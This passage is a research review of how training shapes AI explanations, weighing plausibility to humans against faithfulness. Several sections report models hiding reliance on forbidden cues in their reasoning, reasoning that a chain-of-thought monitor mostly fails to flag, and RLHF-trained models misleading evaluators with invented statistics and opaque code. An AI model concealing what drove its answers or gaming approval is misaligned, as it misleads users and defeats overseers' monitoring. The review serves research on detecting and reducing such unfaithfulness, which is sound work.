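Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested which of these happens in a small sentiment classifier. The usual method adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels. The second penalizes differences between human highlights and the classifier's own attribution scores, and λ sets how much they count. A common choice of score is the attention in the network's top layer, which is cheap to compute. Ferreira and colleagues trained on it and then looked at the same classifier through attribution methods that had played no part in the training. The table gives agreement with human highlights, where 50 is what a random ordering of the words would score, and F1, a measure of classification performance, on the original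 test set:

| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Labels and top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
| Labels and attention across all layers, strictly enforced | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 |

ALTI and DecompX trace each word's influence through the whole network. Training a classifier's top-layer attention to match human explanations more than doubled its agreement with them, but hardly changed the results from ALTI and DecompX. The training had apparently changed the last layer, while the classifier kept using the same words in lower layers.

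For the last row, the researchers combined attention from every layer and constrained the explanation loss to stay near the lowest value they could reach. The attributions from every method then moved closer to the human highlights, so the classifier probably came to rely on the highlighted words. Its F1 fell by about 3 points on reviews from the same source as its training data and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on reviews from other sources.

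Earlier researchers had hoped that training classifiers to use sensible words would help them cope with unfamiliar text. Training on top-layer attention raised F1 on one unfamiliar set of reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer runs went badly. But that classifier relied only slightly more than before on the words people had highlighted, so greater reliance on them cannot easily explain the gain. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small models on human highlights for six tasks and found no consistent effect on performance, although BERT, an older Google model, did improve on unfamiliar subject matter.

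### Training the classifier to fit its highlights

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, tried to get human-like highlights without making them unfaithful. Their system has a task model that chooses the label and an extractor that scores each word for the explanation. The two train together on one loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

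The α values are weights, and each term has its own job:

- The task term rewards correct labels.
- The comprehensiveness term makes the correct label less likely when the highlighted words are missing.
- The sufficiency term keeps the correct label likely when only the highlighted words remain.
- The plausibility term trains the extractor to highlight the words that people highlighted.

The faithfulness terms adjust the task model but can't directly adjust the extractor, because gradients don't pass through the all-or-nothing choice of the top-scoring words. So the extractor learns to copy human highlights, and the task model changes until the copied highlights describe it. In one version, the two models share most of their layers, and all the terms affect those shared layers.

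Chan and colleagues report that their best version beat the strongest rivals by an average of 32.9% over five datasets. That figure comes from a composite that rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the three goals. It therefore depends on which methods are in the comparison, and it can hide a loss on one goal behind a gain on another. The raw scores on SST, a set of film review sentences, are easier to interpret:

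| Training | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, explained by an attribution method | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Labels and plausibility, separate models | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Labels and faithfulness | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| All three, separate models | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| All three, shared layers | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

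Training for plausibility alone barely changed faithfulness. Adding the faithfulness terms more than doubled comprehensiveness, and agreement with human highlights was still high, at 85.8 out of 100 for separate models and 82.6 for shared layers. Training for labels and faithfulness, without human highlights, resulted in an agreement score of 48.1.

The accuracy column shows no clear loss, but it isn't precise enough to rule out a small one. In the plausibility-only version, the extractor is a separate model and can't affect the labels, so that version's one-point lead over ordinary training must come from something else, such as variation between runs. The other one-point differences may not be effects of the training method either.

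In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers removed the extractor and trained the task model to depend on fixed sets of words. With the words people had marked, comprehensiveness was 0.232. With the unmarked words, it was 0.242, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Sufficiency was clearly worse for the unmarked words (0.357 against 0.249), so the human choice still mattered. But a classifier can evidently learn to depend on words that nobody considers relevant, so this kind of faithfulness doesn't show that it decides for good reasons.

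Chan and colleagues also point out a weakness in training models to match human highlights. People mark the words that justify the correct label, so when the model gives a different label, those words justify an answer it didn't give. In a user study, five annotators saw 50 review sentences with highlights and guessed which label the model had chosen. They were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX highlights, but 41.2% of the time with highlights from A2R+P, a rival system also trained on human highlights. The second figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing. A2R+P's highlights closely resembled human ones, but its labels were often wrong, so the highlights pointed annotators to the correct label instead of the one the model had chosen.

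Highlights may not have helped in that study. Annotators who saw no highlights chose the correct label 92% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw human highlights.

### Varying the weight on human highlights

Both of those methods include the explanation in the training loss. Resck, Raimundo and Poco deliberately left it out in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024). They trained only the classifier, then used LIME to see which words mattered.

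Their contrastive rationale loss shows the classifier fragments of each text. One fragment, *r*, contains the words people marked, and the others, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, contain random words from the same text. If *g* is the classifier's raw score for the correct class, the loss for one text is

$$L_{\text{rationale}} = -\ln \frac{e^{g(r)}}{e^{g(r)} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{g(n_j)}}$$

Suppose the marked words "great movie" score 3 and two random fragments score 1 each. The fraction is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If all three fragments scored the same, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss would be 1.10. The classifier lowers the loss by responding more strongly to the marked words than to the rest of the text.

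The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{task}} + w_2 L_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

With *w*₁ = 1 this is ordinary training. As *w*₂ grows, the classifier fits the labels somewhat less closely and relies more on the marked words. Each pair of weights produces one model, and the best models form the Pareto frontier. In the main experiment, an algorithm chose the weights for 30 models, concentrating on parts of the frontier it had not yet covered. For the language models, only the final layer was trained, which keeps the problem simple enough to find the true optimum for each pair of weights.

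The researchers then picked one model for each classifier and dataset and compared it with ordinary training. In this table, a positive number is an improvement in every column, and plausibility is agreement between LIME's scores and human highlights on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
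| Hate speech, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Hate speech, word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews, BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews, word counts | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
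| Tweets, BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets, word counts | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Accuracy fell on hate speech and changed little elsewhere. The only large gain in plausibility came with a loss of more than 9 points of accuracy, and most of the other gains were about a point or less. On film reviews, agreement with people started at about 11 out of 100 and barely changed. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the models by eye from plots of the test results.

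Resck and colleagues conclude that the explanations stayed faithful, since sufficiency improved much more than comprehensiveness declined. But sufficiency measures how well a classifier does on highlighted words alone, and the new loss trains it on such fragments, so some or all of the improvement may come from the classifier getting used to fragments. Comparing it with a classifier trained on random fragments of the same length would show how much of the improvement comes from the human highlights.

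Resck and colleagues kept LIME out of the loss because they did not want to teach the model "how to tweak the explainer", and they later use the same point in an ethical defence of plausibility. Ferreira and colleagues' result with top-layer attention is a good example of what Resck and colleagues hoped to avoid. If the explainer plays no part in training, the classifier is not rewarded for making its explanations look human while basing its predictions on something else. This protection depends on LIME explaining the classifier reasonably well, which Resck and colleagues assume.

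It also doesn't make their method clearly better in practice. In their comparison with a BERT model whose attention was trained on human highlights of hate speech, their model had slightly higher plausibility (73.0 against 72.0), slightly lower accuracy (66.5% against 67.5%) and noticeably lower comprehensiveness (0.40 against 0.53).

A developer who can't accept any loss of accuracy can leave the classifier unchanged and train a simpler model to imitate it. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, did this for a neural network that assigns 8,922 medical codes to hospital discharge summaries. They trained one linear model per code to predict the network's output from the words in the summary. These models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's, compared with −0.20 for linear models trained on the true codes.

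A classifier used in place of a clinician rated 65 of the linear models' 99 explanations as informative, compared with 48 of the network's own. The network still assigns the codes, so accuracy doesn't change. But matching outputs is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. If a drug and a disease usually appear together, the linear model can give the same output as the network by relying on the drug's name when the network relies on the disease's, or vice versa.

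### From highlights to written reasons

These experiments concern highlighted words, mostly from classifiers far smaller than a modern chat model, but two of the problems apply equally to written explanations. Human explanations may give reasons for a label the model didn't choose, and training may change the model's explanation without changing its decision. The second problem is probably harder to control in written text. Researchers can at least delete highlighted words from the input, whereas a large model can learn to write an entirely different justification without changing how it decides, much as the sentiment classifier changed its top-layer attention.

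As a precaution, Resck and colleagues' approach suggests training a model to base its answers on the reasons people use, without training its explanations. If the explanations then became more like people's, the change would be more likely to reflect how the model reaches its answers, though this would not be certain because the same weights produce both the answers and the explanations.

Early attempts trained models to imitate explanations people had written. According to *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Camburu and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly when they did this, whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

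Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, replaced human-written examples with automatic scores for the qualities they thought people want. Their method, MARIO, trains a model with 0.7 billion parameters to write its reasoning and then its answer. The model starts by imitating reasoning from GPT-3, keeping only cases where GPT-3 answered correctly. After that it trains on four rewards:

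- Plausibility is the score that a separate model, built to judge commonsense statements, gives the reasoning.
- Diversity is lower when the text repeats itself.
- Task correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Consistency is how much the reasoning helps another model reach the correct answer.

For consistency, the researchers train one judge that sees the question *Q* and the reasoning *R*, and another that sees only the question:

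$$\text{consistency} = p_{QR}(\text{correct answer} \mid Q, R) - p_Q(\text{correct answer} \mid Q)$$

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 without the reasoning and 0.7 with it, consistency is 0.2. During training, the model writes many responses, and a program sorts them by score and puts a label for each score in front of the text. The model learns which text goes with which labels. After training, the model is given the labels for the highest scores.

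The fairest comparison is with a model that trained repeatedly on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer, with no reward for quality. The MARIO figures are for the better of two versions on each dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, correct answers only | Accuracy, MARIO | Plausibility, correct answers only | Plausibility, MARIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 61.6% | 65.1% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
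| QuaRel | 79.5% | 79.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.9% | 66.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| NumerSense | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| QASC | 57.8% | 60.2% | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Plausibility and accuracy did not conflict here. Better reasoning can lead to better answers when the model writes it before the answer, and a small model has plenty of room to improve on both. On OpenBookQA, the two methods had almost the same scores, but annotators preferred MARIO's reasoning on about 70% of questions and the other method's on 23%.

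The researchers had to choose the rewards carefully. When they used a weak automatic score for factual correctness as a reward, the model learned to repeat safe statements, such as "a snow leopard is a cat." When they added a reward for variety, it began leaving its reasoning unfinished.

None of the four rewards measures what influenced the model's answer. Cheah and colleagues object that the consistency reward favours reasoning that makes an outside judge more likely to pick the correct label, and that it may discourage a model from disclosing its biases. In one OpenBookQA question, for example, the correct answer is that the sun's energy is reusable. If a user suggests "expensive" and the model adopts that answer, reasoning that mentions the suggestion would make the judge less likely to pick "reusable", so it would score badly. A short account of renewable energy would score well on consistency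 even if the model then answered "expensive".

The objection correctly describes what this reward measures, but it doesn't show that MARIO makes models less faithful. The reward for correct answers also discourages the model from following a misleading suggestion, so training might remove the suggestion's influence instead of hiding it. Cue tests before and after training could show which happens. Ramnath and colleagues describe consistency as faithfulness toward the correct answer, not faithfulness to the model. Their human evaluation also centers on the correct answer, since annotators saw that answer with each question instead of the model's.

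### Large models that already sound like people

Large models may not need this training to give human-like explanations. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, asked four open-weight chat models to classify texts and then list the words that justified the label. They compared these lists with human highlights and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that traces an output back through the network. On English film reviews, three models agreed with the human highlights at 0.53 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fourth, Mixtral, reached 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with the human highlights was mostly close to zero.

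These models' self-explanations were much more plausible than those from LRP, an attribution method, and appeared about as faithful, judging by how much the model's confidence fell when the researchers masked the words chosen as explanations.

Two features of the study make that result less encouraging. The models explained only their correct answers, so the study left out the cases where a model's own reasons are least likely to match human ones. For the film reviews, the prompt also included roughly how many words people had marked, because the models listed 80% of the text when they had no limit.

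The masking test may not have been very sensitive either. LRP often ranked words in the instructions as more influential than any in the text, and masking the words it ranked highest in the text had little effect. Human highlights scored about as well as the models' own lists, even though the annotators knew nothing about the models. Either the models rely on the same words as people, or the test can't detect the difference.

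Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar comparison in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. They asked three models to name the phrases that had most influenced their labels for film reviews and food recalls. The phrases correlated with human highlights but did not fully match how the models chose their labels. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Mind the Gap*. They suggest that the phrases are the model's guesses at an explanation, based on its training data.

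The two conclusions are compatible because Brandl and Eberle found self-explanations about as faithful as one attribution method, which may be a weak standard, while Randl and colleagues asked whether they were fully faithful. The findings on plausibility do conflict, though. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) reports that attribution methods generally agreed with people better than prompted explanations did and were also more faithful, especially after the models were fine-tuned on the task. Which kind of explanation seems more human evidently depends on the attribution method, the task and the model's training.

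Randl and colleagues' solution is to check explanations instead of training the model. They ask the model to edit a text so that its label would change. Because the edits often fail, they sample several varied ones, run each through the model, and keep those that change the label. The resulting explanations were plausible, and the model's change of label confirmed that the edits affected its output. The approach was also 16 times faster on average than SHAP, a popular attribution method.

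Larger models produce better edits of this kind. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, each doubling of model size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked, so faithfulness and human agreement rose together across the ten models. But asking a given model to identify the key words before editing raised agreement and lowered faithfulness. A developer who sees both scores improve in a bigger model can't assume that raising one will raise the other.

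Admoni and colleagues trained written explanations to agree with attribution scores, whereas MARIO rewarded plausibility without testing what influenced the answer. A reward that combined the two would face the problem that Chan and colleagues identified in human highlights. When the model's answer differs from the correct label, a human justification of that label would misdescribe the model, however plausible it seemed. The reward could therefore count resemblance to human reasons only when the model's answer matches the label those reasons support.

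## Training explanations on human approval

The rewards in MARIO were proxies for qualities its designers thought people want. Developers of chat models usually ask people directly which responses they prefer and train a reward model on their choices. A high score from that model partly reflects plausibility and partly other qualities the raters cared about, such as correctness and following instructions.

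A reward model scores only the text, so it can't determine any better than a human rater whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. If a model used something it should have ignored, an honest response discloses this, and a response that leaves it out looks better. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the tendency to score plausible explanations above faithful ones "faithfulness bias".

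Selection can turn a consistent preference of this kind into a large effect. Suppose a model answers math questions with an answer key in the prompt, and the instructions forbid using the key. All the numbers in this example are invented. A judge ranks the responses as shown, and a program keeps the best of four:

| Response | Share of single responses | Judge's ranking | Share after best-of-four selection |
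|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, silent about the key | 65% | First | 98.5% |
| Correct, admits using the key | 10% | Second | 1.1% |
| Wrong | 25% | Last | 0.4% |

The judge picks an admission only if none of the four responses is both correct and silent, and at least one is an admission. The probability of this is

$$0.35^4 - 0.25^4 = 0.0150 - 0.0039 = 0.0111$$

Admissions fall from 10% to about 1%, and accuracy rises from 75% to over 99%. A judge that ignored admissions would raise accuracy just as much, but about 13% of the selected responses would be admissions, a difference that a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss.

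The example doesn't show how many of the responses that don't mention the key relied on it. A model that solved the problem without the key has no use of it to report, so fewer mentions are a bad sign only if the key still influences the answers. To find out, researchers have to remove the key, ask again, and see whether the answers change.

### Two tasks with a forbidden cue

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) ran this kind of experiment. They had earlier shown that training a classifier's top-layer attention changed its explanations more than its decisions.

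In the first task, Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra question. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems. Two have solutions, and one of those two is the question itself. The prompt tells the model not to use the solutions. In the second task, BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence such as "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service and products". The prompt asks it not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job. The cue is the solution in Math Book and the profession in BiasQA.

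The researchers used two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two public reward models scored the responses, one based on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and the other on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers used the scores to select the best of 16 responses, and also for DPO, where they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses to each question.

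To test for unfaithfulness, they asked each question again without the cue. They replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". An explanation counts as unfaithful if all of these hold:

- The model gives the correct answer (Math Book) or the stereotypical one (BiasQA).
- It does not give that answer when the cue is missing.
- Its reasoning does not acknowledge the cue.

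A larger Llama model classified whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. It agreed with the researchers' labels 95% of the time on Math Book but only 79% on BiasQA, where it tended to label reasoning as acknowledging the cue when it didn't.

The researchers also checked how the Gemma reward model scores admissions. For 200 algebra questions, they had a language model write a wrong response, a correct response that didn't mention the book, and a correct response that admitted using it. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the correct responses that admitted using the book scored lower than those that didn't mention it. Without that instruction, both kinds of correct response scored highly. The penalty therefore came from the instruction, not from admissions being harder to read or less convincing in general.

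### What selection and training did

These are the results of best-of-16 selection for the 8-billion-parameter model with the Gemma reward model:

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book accuracy, solution present | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book accuracy, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book responses acknowledging the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA stereotypical answers, profession present | 56.7% | 72.4% |
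| BiasQA stereotypical answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA responses acknowledging a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

On Math Book, accuracy rose and acknowledgment fell, as in the invented example, but acknowledgment fell by only two or three questions out of 254, about the size of the variation between runs. Much of the accuracy gain was legitimate, since accuracy rose by 22 points even without the solution. The advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. More importantly, the model relied on the solution and almost never mentioned it, both before and after selection.

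BiasQA gives stronger evidence that selection made things worse. The profession raised the rate of stereotypical answers by 7.6 points in single responses and by 20.9 points after selection, while acknowledgment rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues also report that the share of unfaithful responses grew steadily with the number of responses to choose from. Part of this growth arises because they compared the selected response to the version with the cue against a randomly chosen response to the version without it. Selected math answers are more often correct even when there is no solution to copy, so the measured share would grow even if the model never used the book. The table avoids this by applying the same selection with and without the cue.

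With DPO, the share of unfaithful explanations on BiasQA rose from 13.7% to 20.8% using the Gemma reward model but was essentially unchanged, at 13.2%, using the Llama reward model. On Math Book, the share rose slightly from 24.8%, to 27.2% with Gemma and 25.7% with Llama.

These percentages probably include many cases in which the cue didn't affect the answer. On BiasQA, the untrained model chose the stereotypical pronoun only 4.8 points more often with the profession than without it, yet the test counted 13.7% of its explanations as unfaithful. For both figures to hold, at least about 9% of the answers must have changed in the opposite direction, becoming stereotypical when the profession was removed. A stereotype about the profession can't explain those changes, so small changes in wording evidently affect this model's answers a good deal.

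The difference between the two rates cancels out such changes. With the Gemma reward model, this difference grew from 4.8 to 17.6 percentage points, while the acknowledgment rate stayed at about 26%. This is better evidence that training made the model rely more on stereotypes without acknowledging them more often.

The smaller model changed most on Math Book. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses, its unfaithful explanations rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with either reward model. Its accuracy rose from 51.3% to almost 89% with the solution present, but only from 33.5% to just under 50% without it.

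### Telling the reward model about the cue

The researchers' remedy gives the reward model some of the information it lacks. Before scoring a response, they compare its answer with one the language model gave without the cue. If the comparison suggests that the cue influenced the answer, they add an acknowledgment to the response, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

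They tried two rules for adding it. The first adds the sentence whenever the two answers differ, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. The second adds it only if the answer was correct or stereotypical with the cue and not without it. This table gives the share of unfaithful explanations from the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO. "Single" is the model's most likely response, and "majority" uses 16 sampled responses:

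| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Llama reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Llama, first rule | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama, second rule | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, first rule | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
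| Gemma, second rule | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

On BiasQA, both rules reduced unfaithful explanations to below the untrained model's level. On Math Book, the second rule helped a little and the first hardly helped. By the majority measure, every trained model was still less faithful there than the untrained one.

The second rule also worked better in best-of-16 selection. With the Gemma reward model, it lowered Math Book accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5% and stereotypical answers from 72.4% to 57.5%. These drops closed 41% and 71% of the gap to the results without the cue, compared with 9% and 32% for the first rule.

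Math Book accuracy includes answers that the model took from the forbidden solution, so a model that obeyed the instruction would score lower, and the drop in accuracy is not in itself a drawback. The same selection reached 78.6% when there was no solution to copy, which is a better target than 93.6%. Some of the lost correct answers may still have been the model's own work, because an answer can change between two attempts by chance.

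The remedy mostly discourages using the cue and does little to encourage admitting it. The researchers add the same sentence to responses whether they admit or hide using the cue, so hiding it no longer helps, but admitting it earns no extra reward. In best-of-16 selection with the second rule, the acknowledgment rate barely changed, from 1.7% to 1.8% on Math Book and from 30.3% to 29.0% on BiasQA. It did rise on BiasQA after DPO with the Gemma reward model, from 25.8% to about 30%.

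Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from knowing which responses had used the cue. That information was probably unreliable on Math Book, because the researchers compared each response with only one answer given without the solution, and this model's algebra answers vary between attempts. Several attempts without the solution would give a better estimate of whether the model needed it.

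The method also requires developers to know in advance which cue is off limits and to remove it cleanly. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having a language model find protected details and rewrite the prompt without them, but they did not test this. The method made little difference when they gave the Math Book models 300 software questions in the same format. They measured what two reward models favoured but collected no human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would find the resulting explanations more plausible.

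### Whether the conflict needs an instruction

In Ferreira and colleagues' check, the reward model penalized admissions only when the prompt forbade using the solutions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that a reward model can favor responses without such admissions in other circumstances too. They collected pairs of responses in which a cue had swayed a model to the same answer, but only one response acknowledged the cue's influence. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, scored the response without the acknowledgment higher in 63% of the pairs from a Gemini model and 71% of those from a Qwen model, excluding ties.

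Some of the prompts asked the model not to be biased, which could explain a penalty for admitting bias, but the preference for responses that didn't mention the cue was also strong in prompts without that request, where the cue was a professor's opinion or a mark beside an answer. The two researchers suggest that a reward model may misclassify an honest mention of a cue as fabricated, and that users may prefer a simple answer to one that shows doubt. Always choosing the shorter response selected the one that didn't mention the cue 69% to 82% of the time, so a penalty for long answers could also reduce admissions, even if nobody objects to them.

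This evidence is indirect, because the researchers used GPT-4o in place of reward models they couldn't access, and they didn't train any model on its scores. They also prompted GPT-4o to favour responses that follow the user's instructions, which isn't quite the same as asking it which response people would prefer.

Chua and Evans think reward models may help explain why older chat models rarely mention cues. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained mainly on rewards for correct answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it changed the answer. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base model, did so in 7%. A rule that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the response mentions the cue. Weighing the cue in writing may also help a model get the answer right.

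The two models differ in other ways, though. A Llama model trained only to imitate R1's reasoning described the professor's influence 48% of the time; before that training, it almost never did. Learning a long, exploratory style of reasoning may therefore be enough to produce most of the difference, regardless of the reward.

Rewarding only the output doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will be open about what it is doing either. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models, the largest of them gpt-oss-120b, on rewards that contradicted the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured exceeding it. In another, the prompt asked for a fair judgment between two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one from a Gemini model over the one from Claude. On both tasks,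 the models learned to follow the reward at least 93% of the time. In the word-limit task, their reasoning mostly still discussed staying within the limit, though the output could be three times too long. Across all tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that violated the prompt.

This is the closest test of the problem on larger models, but it does not repeat Ferreira and colleagues' experiment because its rewards were fixed rules, not learned preferences. It shows that a conflict between the prompt and the reward can make reasoning misleading even when no judge reads it. Yan and Hewitt found that models became much more open when the training prompts described what the reward favoured. The monitor's score rose by an average of 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure. With the description in the prompt, models could follow the reward without silently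 departing from everything the prompt said.

### Approval without accuracy

Training for approval can also separate plausibility from accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models and asked people to judge the results. For reading questions, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

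The researchers trained the reading model on two different rewards. One came from general preferences that users of a public chatbot comparison site had expressed, and the other from people's judgments of arguments like the model's own. The programming reward was passing the two simplest official tests, because the students relied heavily on simple tests when they judged programs. Each cell in the last two columns gives the figure before and after training:

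| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, reports a 1.8-point drop for the general preference reward. With the other reading reward, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

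Wen and colleagues also rewarded some models for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore probably came from the gap between what the other models' rewards measured and what was correct, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

In one example, the model was asked what would happen if money moved to open-access journals, and it wrongly chose the answer that publishers would have more funds. Before training, it gave a loose argument about subscriptions and publication fees. After training, it supported the same answer with made-up quotations full of precise figures, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Both versions invented evidence, but the evaluators found the trained model's evidence more convincing.

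The programming results show that programs can win approval without being readable. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had trouble following them and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the original's mistake was easy to find. The reward in this task was a substitute for human approval, but its correlation with the students' judgments (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different students' judgments (0.63).

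None of these results measure faithfulness. In the open-access example, the model outputs its choice before its argument, so the argument is a post-hoc explanation, and the made-up statistic in it could hardly have led to the choice. But the untrained model also made up evidence, and nobody tested whether training made the model's explanations less faithful.

A newer study with a larger model found that training on preferences did little to help readers. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written short posts. Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, listed features to look for but gave no verdict. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train Qwen.

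Readers without explanations correctly judged whether posts were AI-written an estimated 50.2% of the time. With explanations trained on preferences or produced by four other comparison methods, they were right 51.2% to 55.2% of the time. Explanations trained on a model of readers' actual decisions raised this to 63.8%. The preference-trained explanations did not help readers recognize AI-written posts, but they did not clearly mislead them either, a milder result than the one from 2024.

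Training on readers' decisions also rewarded explanations that led readers to the correct label. The resulting explanations pointed to features people associate with AI in 81.4% of AI-written posts, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Readers may have inferred a verdict from the choice of features instead of learning from the reasons. Shu and colleagues did not test whether the listed features had influenced Qwen's judgment, so readers' accuracy may have improved without any gain in faithfulness.

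### Evidence that post-training can help

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, expected training on human feedback to lower faithfulness and found the opposite. They compared the instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models with the untuned versions on medical exam questions. Their test changes or removes a concept in a question, such as a symptom, and measures how much the model's answers shift over 25 attempts. A language model then judges which concepts the explanation presents as important. The score is the correlation between the measured effects and the importance that the explanation implies, with a 90% confidence interval in brackets:

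| Model | Untuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.084 [−0.206, 0.377] | 0.217 [−0.066, 0.510] |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.019 [−0.269, 0.312] | 0.286 [−0.010, 0.585] |

Both scores rose, but the test had only 20 questions. The intervals for the two versions overlap widely, and all four include zero. Accuracy rose as well, from 40% to 44% for the smaller model and from 53% to 68% for the larger one. (Another table in the same paper gives the larger tuned model 78%, alongside the identical faithfulness score.)

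McMillan and colleagues doubt that better explanations account for the whole increase. The untuned models changed their answers more erratically when the question changed, and they wrote longer and more confusing explanations, which may have added noise to the scoring. Instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human approval.

They see their result as partly confirming Siegel and colleagues' much larger study, though that study found no clear benefit from tuning beyond changes in explanation length. Such disagreements are common, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes contradictory findings about what affects faithfulness to differences in methods and models.

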